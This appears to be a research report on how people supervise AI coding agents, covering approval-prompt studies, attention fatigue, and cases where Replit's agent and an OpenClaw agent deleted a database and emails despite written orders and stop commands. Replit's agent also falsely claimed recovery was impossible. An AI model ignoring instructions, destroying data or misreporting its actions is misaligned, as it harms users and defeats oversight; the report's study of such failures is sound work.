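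Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next action when prompted. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise programming, where mistakes are usually easy to undo.

The figures are also consistent with users growing complacent. Someone who has watched the agent succeed hundreds of times may turn off the prompts because they are tedious, and then also pay less attention to the screen. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because the published averages combine all sessions and so don't show whether people interrupt during the auto-approved ones. For example, experienced users might auto-approve 40% of their sessions and interrupt 5% of the turns in them, no more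 than beginners do overall. If they interrupted 11.7% of turns in their other sessions, and all sessions had the same number of turns, the average would still be 9%. The increase in interruptions would then come entirely from sessions with prompts.

Most interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% the user already had enough help, and in 5% the user had changed what they wanted. Users who stop the agent to add a forgotten requirement are supervising it, but they haven't necessarily caught a mistake.

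The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone. Most turns may need no intervention, so this isn't evidence of neglect either.

### Who is still there after 750 sessions

Comparing new users with experienced ones doesn't show whether people change their habits as they gain experience, because the users who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the product but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

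The most experienced users in Anthropic's comparison were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day. They may have been more comfortable with auto-approve from the start.

Users also often had a newer model by their 750th session than in their tenth. If the agent was making fewer mistakes, more auto-approval could simply be calibrated trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so these results call for some caution.

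Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input even if the users were no more vigilant. It adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

The usage study did not measure missed errors, so its results could reflect good supervision, complacency, or each in different users. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same users over time, account for model changes, and count the harmful actions users failed to stop.

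Independent records suggest that developers do much of their supervision after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they divided the coding between themselves and the agent. They asked for corrections after roughly 46% of prompts, once the turn was over. Even people who left all the code to the agent did this. Although a later correction can fix a badly written function, it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

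The two sets of records differ on how often Claude Code stops on its own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that it asked more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, it asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Different samples and definitions may explain the gap, but users can't safely assume that the agent will speak up when it is unsure.

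### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company took this as a sign that many people approve commands without reviewing each one, though it accepted that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful reviewers would also approve most prompts.

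Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and the rest are fine. The table compares four imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous requests stopped | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 990 (99%) | 10 | 0 |
| Catches every danger but is too cautious | 970 (97%) | 10 | 20 |
| Catches 13.6% of dangers | 970 (97%) | 1.4 | 28.6 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

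A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these requests, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. Of the two reviewers who approve 97%, one stops all ten dangerous requests and the other lets eight or nine of them through. A 97% approval rate therefore does not show overreliance.

The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer stops. In the two-by-two table of right and wrong actions, it is 100% minus the overreliance rate. Ordinary usage records rarely include it because someone would first have to determine which requests were dangerous. Experimenters can avoid this problem by supplying a request they know is dangerous.

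### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. During a session in a test environment, each tester had to approve or refuse one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The command never ran, even when testers approved it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The sample is large enough that the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. A larger source of uncertainty is that the testers may not have behaved as developers do on their own projects.

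The testers had little of their own at stake, and a tester who expected no harm from a bad command had little reason to refuse it. Developers say they are more careful when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers could therefore have caught a smaller share of bad commands than a developer working on a live system would.

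On the other hand, the testers knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it measured, and this could have made them more attentive than usual. This study can't show which influence was stronger.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because a low human catch rate supported its decision to make automatic review the default in Claude Code on most of its plans. It announced that decision when it published the figures. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection from malicious instructions. The human catch rate would also benefit from independent confirmation.

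Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when Claude is making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). A developer who checks a few important actions may be more likely to notice a dangerous command than a tester in the middle of a long series of routine ones. The advice would make little sense if people always missed six dangerous commands in seven.

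Yan's experiment partly supports this idea. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, more than four times the testers' catch rate. But more than a third of the actions they saw were unwanted, and people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. The two catch rates also don't measure quite the same skill, because Yan's participants judged everyday actions such as posting online, and an action that exceeds a request is not always dangerous.

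### Does attention wear off?

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, they would stop an average of about 1.7 of the ten dangerous requests in the example early in a session, and about 0.5 later on.

The drop may reflect fatigue, differences between the testers, or both, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who saw it after 50 prompts may have included more people who worked fast and approved everything from the beginning. Anthropic did not publish the number of testers in each group or explain how it decided when each tester would see the command. If the timing was random, the drop is good evidence that attention declines.

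Developers' own accounts make a real decline in care plausible. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of developers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away.

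A user may also approve requests more readily because the earlier ones were harmless. After 50 harmless requests, she has good evidence that this agent's requests are usually harmless, so it is reasonable for her to approve the next one more readily. Her trust may be well calibrated to the average request, but that doesn't help her recognise the rare harmful one, which the prompts are meant to help her catch.

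Careful reading also takes a lot of time. Suppose that glancing at a prompt takes 5 seconds and catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, while reading it properly takes 30 seconds and catches all of them. If ten of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, glancing at all 1,000 takes 83 minutes and stops an average of 1.4 dangerous requests, or about one per hour. Reading them properly takes 8 hours 20 minutes and stops all ten, or one every 50 minutes. Careful reading stops slightly more dangerous requests per hour, but it takes up a working day. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

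If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a working day of reading requests prevents a single bad action. That is worthwhile if the action would wipe a company's customer data, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file. A person who approves without reading may have made this calculation or may have stopped thinking about the prompts, and the approval looks the same in the records.

### When reading the prompt is not enough

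Even an attentive user can judge an action only by what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. The two groups must overlap, since they total 111.

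Approval prompts usually show a command, not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Reading the prompt carefully doesn't help users catch a problem in the script unless they also open it.

The 80 cases are 28% of the reports, but this does not show that auto-approve is especially dangerous. Judging that would require knowing how much of all agent use runs on auto-approve, including the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

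According to Anthropic, 62% of users have reduced the number of prompts they see, either by running Claude Code with permission checks off or by telling it not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Choosing "don't ask again" can turn one hurried decision into a rule that covers many later ones. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may approve out of fatigue.

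The new default also means that a further rise in sessions without manual approval would be weak evidence that people trust the agent more. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists automatic review as the default for terminal sessions in recent versions. When the February study came out, users had to choose auto-approve, which at least suggested that they were willing to let the agent work alone. Now users see fewer prompts even if they change nothing.

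### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The same people may approve commands with little scrutiny and still disagree with the agent about what it should do.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared different approval requests and found that plans and previews of file changes show the user the most information, while the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, shows the least. A programmer who knows that her team avoids a certain database can object when she sees it in a plan, but a command that installs a package might not reveal the same choice.

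Plans are also less frequent, and rejecting one early saves the work of undoing it later. But many rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. A user may reject a sound plan because she has remembered another requirement or prefers a different design. Like the 97%, the 39% is not a catch rate, because Anthropic did not report how many plans were bad. It does show that users are willing to say no, which the approval rate for commands might cast doubt on.

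An agent can still influence the judgement of a person who thinks about its proposal. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an invented advice programme for farms. The analysts made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. For each decision, the researchers randomly chose one of two reasonable options and told the agent to argue for it without misrepresenting the data.

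The analysts sided with the agent in 86% of decisions, when about 50% would have been expected if it had no influence. Among those who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument, 60% switched when it disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Yet 52% of those who answered a final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

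Both options were reasonable, so the analysts made no mistake in following the agent, and the experiment didn't measure how many bad plans they would have accepted. They may also have changed their minds because they heard a good argument. But the experiment shows that experienced people can take part in every decision and still be led to the agent's choices, so a user's involvement in planning is weak evidence that she would catch a flaw in the plan.

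### What auditing, monitoring and steering demand

Approvals and interruptions are only part of supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found that developers start overseeing an agent before they give it any instructions, by configuring what it may do, and continue while they work out a plan with it. A developer who has restricted an agent to one folder may approve its requests quickly because she has already ruled out the worst outcomes. Anyone who saw her approval rate without knowing about the restriction would think she was careless.

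Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents, including Claude Code, on ordinary scientific tasks. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, they argue that a person can intervene effectively only if she knows enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. Products tend to give users a means to intervene, such as a pause button, without the understanding they need to know when to use it.

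Auditing means checking the work after the agent has finished. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used the speeds of a single fly, which by chance were close to the group's true average. The result passed the automatic check, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's method.

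An auditor who looks only at the answer would miss such a mistake, but checking the whole process can take far longer than the task seems to justify. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. To produce a two-word answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Inc. Russia reports Anthropic's estimate that even its non-technical employees would need half their working day to read everything their agents produce.

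Monitoring an agent as it works adds time pressure. Another of the laboratory's tasks was labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without an error, and the graph still looks plausible. Someone watching every step could easily miss the shift unless they knew to compare the labels with the original frames.

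Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing users a few informative signs of trouble instead of a complete record. The lead researcher, for example, plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling began. This check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it, and it would not reveal a shift of one frame.

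Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to put in their instructions. An agent given only the goal and the data had to fill in the method and could get it wrong, but spelling out every step meant doing much of the work they wanted to delegate. Limits on the agent's access avoid part of this dilemma, because a user can forbid changes to the original recordings without knowing how the analysis should proceed.

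Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because users become complacent and failures are harder to notice. This fits the low catch rate for rare dangerous commands, but harder oversight doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If an agent makes ten dangerous requests in 1,000 and its user catches 60% of them, four get through. If a more reliable agent makes one in 1,000 and its user has only a 5% chance of catching it, fewer than one gets through on average. The more reliable agent therefore does less harm even though its user catches a smaller share of dangerous requests, unless the remaining failures are much more serious.

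The evidence comes mainly from one laboratory and from earlier research, so it shows what good oversight can involve but not how often it fails. Scientists also have stricter needs than many users, because a fruit-fly result that is right by luck is worthless as science. Someone who asks an agent to rename her holiday photographs only needs the names to be right.

Passi and Singh mainly recommend that the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them share the work of oversight, and that anyone responsible for it have time, training and the authority to stop the agent. Otherwise, the user becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that others did more to cause. If a developer approves a destructive command after 60 harmless ones, the log will record her permission, but about 19 out of 20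 testers who had seen that many prompts did the same.

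## Two cases of lost data: Replit's agent and an OpenClaw inbox

A user can also lose data without approving anything. Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue each told an agent in writing not to act without permission, and both agents deleted data anyway. In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based service for building and running software, deleted Lemkin's database. In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Yue, who works at Meta on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The evidence comes mostly from Lemkin's and Yue's own posts and screenshots, although Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed the deletion of Lemkin's data.

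### Nine days with Replit's agent

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. He was trying out "vibe coding", or building software by describing it in plain language. In a post for SaaStr, he wrote that he had made a rough prototype within hours, just for fun, and had then started a second project "for real", a product people would pay for. In the same post, he recommended vibe coding for prototypes and internal tools but warned that commercial software is much harder.

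The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register, covers his posts day by day. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. In three and a half days he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

Lemkin also knew by the eighth day that the agent made unrequested changes, overwrote code and invented data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He declared a code freeze, a period with no changes to the software, and the agent's instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr later counted eleven warnings in capital letters. It is unclear which instruction he repeated eleven times, because The Register quotes his remark about the warnings just after describing a different fault, a database of 4,000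 invented people.

On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his production database during the freeze. The database, which held the app's live data, contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. (Some outlets, including NDTV, reported that the agent had deleted a code base, but the posts by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive describe a database.) Lemkin had not knowingly let the agent work on live data. Replit used a single database for development and for the published app, which his team had never imagined, according to SaaStr's account.

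When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" at empty query results and run commands without permission. It rated the damage at 95 out of 100 and said it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been using Replit for less than two weeks. A language model can write a plausible but false explanation of a failure, so the word "panicked" is poor evidence of what went wrong.

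Another false statement could have made the loss permanent. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said that a rollback reverses database changes. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Lemkin had accused the agent of lying all day, yet he seems to have believed this claim at first. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

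### What Replit changed

On 20 July, Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. That mode would not fully solve Lemkin's problem with freezes. The same day, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds of his first message.

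Replit still separates the development and production databases. According to its current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify it. Data can still be lost indirectly. If the agent deletes a column from the development database, Replit makes the same change to the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The production data therefore still depends partly on a permission prompt, but users have more reason to read this one than one of many routine requests, because it appears only at publication and includes a warning about data loss.

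### From a toy inbox to a real one

Yue had been more cautious. For weeks, her OpenClaw agent had sorted a small "toy" inbox where mistakes hardly mattered, and it had worked well. According to Tom's Hardware, it was already archiving old email from some other accounts when she asked it to look at her personal inbox too. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". She had also removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find in its settings files.

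Yue attributes what happened next to compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version. By her account, her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shortened version left out her instruction not to act. She said that she had not worked out everything, such as whether she had missed one of the proactive instructions.

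The screenshots that Willison describes show her trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:01 pm she wrote "Do not do that", a minute later she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

TechBriefly (2026) put the loss at more than 200 emails. Some later retellings inflated this to the whole inbox, which is unlikely if the inbox was as huge as Yue said. The agent later acknowledged that it had broken her instruction. It said it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to show a plan and get approval first, and promised the deletion would not happen again.

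Windows Central's detailed article *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* does not mention whether Yue recovered the emails or whether OpenClaw's developers changed anything. Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so the loss may have been temporary.

### What each user misjudged

Yue blamed her mistake on overconfidence after weeks of success with the toy inbox. Longer testing would have solved only one of the two problems with that evidence.

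If the agent had tidied the toy inbox 30 times without an error, a 10% failure rate would be unlikely, because an agent that fails that often has only about a 4% chance of such a run. But 30 successes are weak evidence of whether the rate is 5% or 1%. If a serious mistake in the real inbox would lose 99 times what a success gains, the agent must succeed more than 99% of the time to be worth using. It would take about 300 successes in a row to give similarly strong evidence that it does.

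If the toy inbox never filled the model's working text, Yue's instruction stayed intact in every test, so even 10,000 successes would not have shown how the agent behaved without it. The deletion happened when the agent no longer had the instruction. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacked specificity, because it did not change when the conditions did.

After the Replit incident, SaaStr advised giving agents minimal permissions at first and more as they prove reliable. Yue did roughly that, but moving to the real inbox increased the size of the task and the possible loss at once. She could have increased only one of them, for example by running the agent on a full-sized copy of her inbox, where compaction could have done no harm.

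Lemkin's case fits this pattern less well. He did move from a toy project to a serious one, but by the eighth day he had seen enough faults to doubt the agent, and his use of capital letters suggests that he doubted it. His bigger error was misjudging what the agent could reach. If the live database was worth 100 times as much to him as a test one, he could have judged the agent's reliability correctly and still underestimated the risk a hundredfold by assuming that the agent could reach only the test one.

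Both users also treated a written instruction as if it made an action impossible. An instruction only makes an action less likely, whereas an agent without permission to delete cannot delete, whatever text it is given. Even a small chance of breaking a rule adds up over a long job. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 1,000 steps. If eleven reminders cut the chance per step to a tenth of that, the chance over 1,000 steps would still be almost 10%.

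Pochampally found that models follow written rules well, but in those short test cases the rule was always in the model's context. In Yue's long session, it apparently was not. Her orders to stop were also only text, and she finally had to end the program. The agent's new "hard rule" may survive compaction if the software reloads the agent's memory each time, but it is still an instruction that the model could fail to follow.

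Yue could have given her agent read-only access, if her email service offered it, since suggesting what to delete requires only reading. Lemkin had no similar option within Replit because, by SaaStr's account, users could not enforce a freeze.

### Did expertise help?

In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the first thing his chief technology officer ever taught him was never to touch the production database. The rule didn't help because he didn't know he was touching the database. To know that, he needed a specific fact about Replit that he hadn't learned from his general experience in the software business.

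Yue's expertise helped her more. It probably explains the toy inbox, the edited settings files and her ability to trace the failure to compaction within a day or so. It also meant she knew how to kill the processes. But she could study how AI systems go wrong without knowing when one particular program would shorten its instructions.

Many commentators drew a broader lesson from the inbox case. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asked what hope there was for everyone else if a director at Meta had such trouble. The academic Kate Crawford made a similar point on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress, a technology trade fair. The case can't support that lesson, because experts may have more accidents simply by giving agents more to do. If 1,000 experts and 100 novices connect an agent to their real inboxes, and 2% of the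 experts and 5% of the novices lose email, then 20 of the 25 people who lose email are experts, even though expertise more than halves the risk.

### How such cases reach the public

Neither incident shows how often agents delete data. Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the jobs that went well, which people rarely post about. Yue's post had close to 10 million views, probably in large part because of her job title, and the same accident would probably have gone unnoticed if it had happened to someone in an unrelated profession.

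Collections of incidents have the same bias. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an entry, with an AI-written summary, in a monitor that automatically collects cases from news outlets. The AI Incident Database (2026) added the case in June, almost four months later, based on a single news report. Entries in two databases can thus originate from one person's posts. The number of entries might rise because agents fail more often, more people use them, or journalists have become more interested.

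A single case can refute a claim that something never happens. If the users' accounts are accurate, these two cases both show that a clear written order does not always stop an agent.

### Trust after an incident

On 18 July 2025, Lemkin wrote, "I will never trust @Replit again," but he was using it again the next day. By 20 July he had decided that it was not ready for commercial work, though he was delighted with Masad's changes, and by the end of the year he had built more than ten live apps with it. In a later post for SaaStr, he called the agent part of his team and said that people had used the apps over 750,000 times. He wrote like the respondents in Blackbox's survey who would give up an agent after a costly mistake, but he acted more like those who would carry on as before.

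His return may have been sensible. Replit had separated the databases, which reduced what an error could destroy, and he thought the agent had become much better. The 750,000 uses show that the apps were popular, but they don't measure how often the agent made mistakes in building them. He wrote the post after giving a talk at Replit, which may have influenced it. He is also only one person, and his business gained from the apps.

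To find out whether reported incidents change the public's trust, pollsters would have to ask similar people the same question before and after. With random samples of 1,000 each time, a fall from 50% to 47% would be within the margin of error, so they could detect only a larger shift. They would also have to ask about use separately, since Lemkin's trust and use moved in opposite directions within a day. Croud's and Signicat's shopping surveys from the summer of 2026 used different questions on different continents, so they cannot show whether incidents changed trust.

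## Whether plans, warnings and confidence scores correct trust

Lemkin and Yue learned what their agents could do only when they lost data. Designers have tried to correct users' trust before that happens by showing the agent's plan, stating how confident the system is, disclosing its limitations, or warning users who seem to rely on it too much. Most tests of these methods have used systems that only give advice.

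Plans are an exception. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people using an agent that wrote a numbered plan for an everyday task, then turned each main step into one action, such as booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than those in current agents, and acted only in a simulation.

### Taking part in the plan or the work

The study divided 248 online participants into four groups. The first group could change nothing. The second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The third could approve each action, comment on it or replace it with their own, and the fourth could do both. Most people used these options, and 104 of the 121 who could edit plans changed at least one plan.

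All participants did the same six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. Nine people in a pilot study had rated the first three as riskier. The agent's plans were also flawed for those three tasks and correct for the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

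For each task, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant said yes to a plan the researchers had given top marks, or no to any other plan. They counted trust in the execution as calibrated if the participant said yes to a correct result or no to a wrong one. Participants earned a bonus of 5 pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

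| User takes part in | People | Calibrated trust in plan | Calibrated trust in execution | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 63 | 51% | 66% | 54% |
| Execution only | 64 | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| Planning only | 61 | 50% | 64% | 47% |
| Both stages | 60 | 50% | 65% | 56% |

(The figures for trust in execution leave out tasks where a user's edits had made the plan worse.)

Taking part made no significant difference to any of these averages. The 50% average for plans is the same score someone would get by trusting all six original plans without reading them, since three were correct and three flawed.

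The two groups that could not edit plans saw the same six plans, so their scores show how often they trusted each one. People who took part in neither planning nor execution trusted 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the flawed ones. Those who took part only in execution trusted 87% of the correct plans and 89% of the flawed ones. Their trust had almost no resolution, in Lee and See's sense, because it hardly changed with the quality of the plan. If half of all plans are flawed, about half of the plans that such users approve will be flawed.

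The results for the group that could change nothing show how far trust was from the agent's performance.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

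The table also shows a problem with the scoring. Participants judged whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers marked their answers by the quality of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan therefore counted as a mistake, although it worked 78% of the time. Trusting the Japan plan counted as calibrated, although the agent nearly always failed, mainly by picking an itinerary that did not match the request. Scoring by outcome would still show too much trust, since on average 87% of participants trusted a plan and 54% of the results were correct.

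People judged finished work somewhat more accurately than plans. In this group, 11% distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted the result. Even so, about six in ten accepted a wrong itinerary for Japan.

### Why a plausible plan defeats the check

In the currency task, the user asked the agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan's first main step was to log in, and its second was to make the exchanges. The second step had sub-steps for buying the euros and selling the dollars, both with the right amounts, and a last sub-step for confirming that the sale had succeeded.

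But the agent could perform only one action for each main step. It logged in and bought the euros but never sold the dollars. The user had to split the second step in two to get both transactions.

A careful reader would naturally compare the plan with the request and find it complete. The error appears only when the reader compares the plan with what the software will do with it. The tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step, but participants had to remember it and apply it to a plan that looked finished. One commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

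The television repair plan had the opposite fault. Its last step was to tell the user the reservation number, but the agent had no action for that. In the example that He and colleagues give, it submitted the repair request a second time instead. A user who judges plans by how thorough they look would like this one better because of the step that led to the duplicate request.

The limit of one action per step is specific to this experiment, and other agents can take several. The more general problem is that a plan or instruction can be clear in words without a match in the software. Lemkin's code freeze, for example, was clearly worded, but no software restriction enforced it. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, a user would then see a login and a purchase, and could notice that the sale was missing.

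Across all the groups, the agent produced a wrong result for 235 of 717 plans with even the top marks, mostly because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. Checking a plan before approving it therefore doesn't catch the errors an agent makes when carrying it out.

### When taking part helps

Editing plans raised the success rate for the currency exchange from zero to 10–13%. But it lowered the success rate for alarms from 89–95% to 75–82%, because some people spoiled correct plans.

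The net effect of editing depends on how many plans are flawed. If users repair 10% of flawed plans and spoil 10% of correct ones, editing does more good than harm only when more than half of the plans are flawed. As agents improve, users have fewer plans to repair and more to spoil, so users who edit as well as before can start to do more harm than good.

Taking part in execution worked better for the trip to Japan, where users could compare the proposed itinerary directly with the request. It raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. It did not help with the currency exchange when users had been unable to edit the plan, because a user who noticed the missing sale during execution could not add a step.

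People who took part in a stage were less confident about it and reported a heavier workload. Their scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the agent did not differ significantly from other people's. Taking part apparently made them less sure of themselves without helping them tell good work from bad.

People who said they knew more about automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging results (correlation −0.20), and so were people with a stronger general tendency to trust (−0.17). The second result does not support Lee and See's suggestion that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, though both correlations are weak.

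The participants had only pennies at stake, and people may read a plan more closely when their own money is involved. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands, though the plans they reject aren't necessarily the bad ones. The study also excluded four participants who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which may make editing look slightly better than it was.

### Confidence that matches the answer, and confidence that doesn't

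If users cannot spot a bad result by reading it, the system could tell them how sure it is. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the accuracy of such statements matters. In the study, 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered alone, then saw a recommendation labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer.

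The researchers scripted the recommendations so that ten were right and ten wrong, which made the adviser more accurate than unaided people, who had solved about 26% of the puzzles in a pilot study. The confidence label was well calibrated on eight puzzles, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. It was reversed on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five.

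| Measure | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness rating (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people followed right advice or resisted wrong advice. When they already agreed with the adviser, it counts whether their confidence moved in the right direction. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people stuck to a wrong answer with how often they accepted right advice. For both biases, a value of 1 means that the harmful and helpful responses were equally common.

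Miscalibrated confidence labels made both biases worse, but only conservatism bias rose above 1. Participants who started with the right answer kept it more often than not, even when the adviser was confidently wrong. But those who started with the wrong answer mostly kept it when right advice came with low confidence. Labels that understated confidence therefore caused a good deal of underreliance, although warnings about false confidence usually concern overreliance. An agent that expresses low confidence in good work could likewise lead its user to redo it.

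Participants hardly noticed which labels were accurate. They rated advice with calibrated labels only 0.12 points more useful than advice with miscalibrated labels, but they rated confident advice 0.61 points more useful than hesitant advice. A company that judged its agent by user ratings would therefore have more reason to make the agent sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

The 20-point gain probably overstates what real confidence scores can do. Apart from the medium ones, the calibrated labels perfectly separated right advice from wrong. But coding agents often give high estimates to tasks they have failed, so labels based on those estimates would often resemble the miscalibrated ones. Some of the gain may also come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same label on each.

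### A warning that raised trust

Describing a system's limitations in general terms is easier than providing an accurate confidence score for every result. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, five groups received different introductions to the classifier before they judged its predictions. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw two confident examples, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of the same lesion could change the prediction a lot.

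The group given information about limitations gave the predictions an average trust rating of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples. The first group also thought the predictions were more accurate (75% against 69%). A check showed that they had taken in the information about limitations, which ought to make people more cautious.

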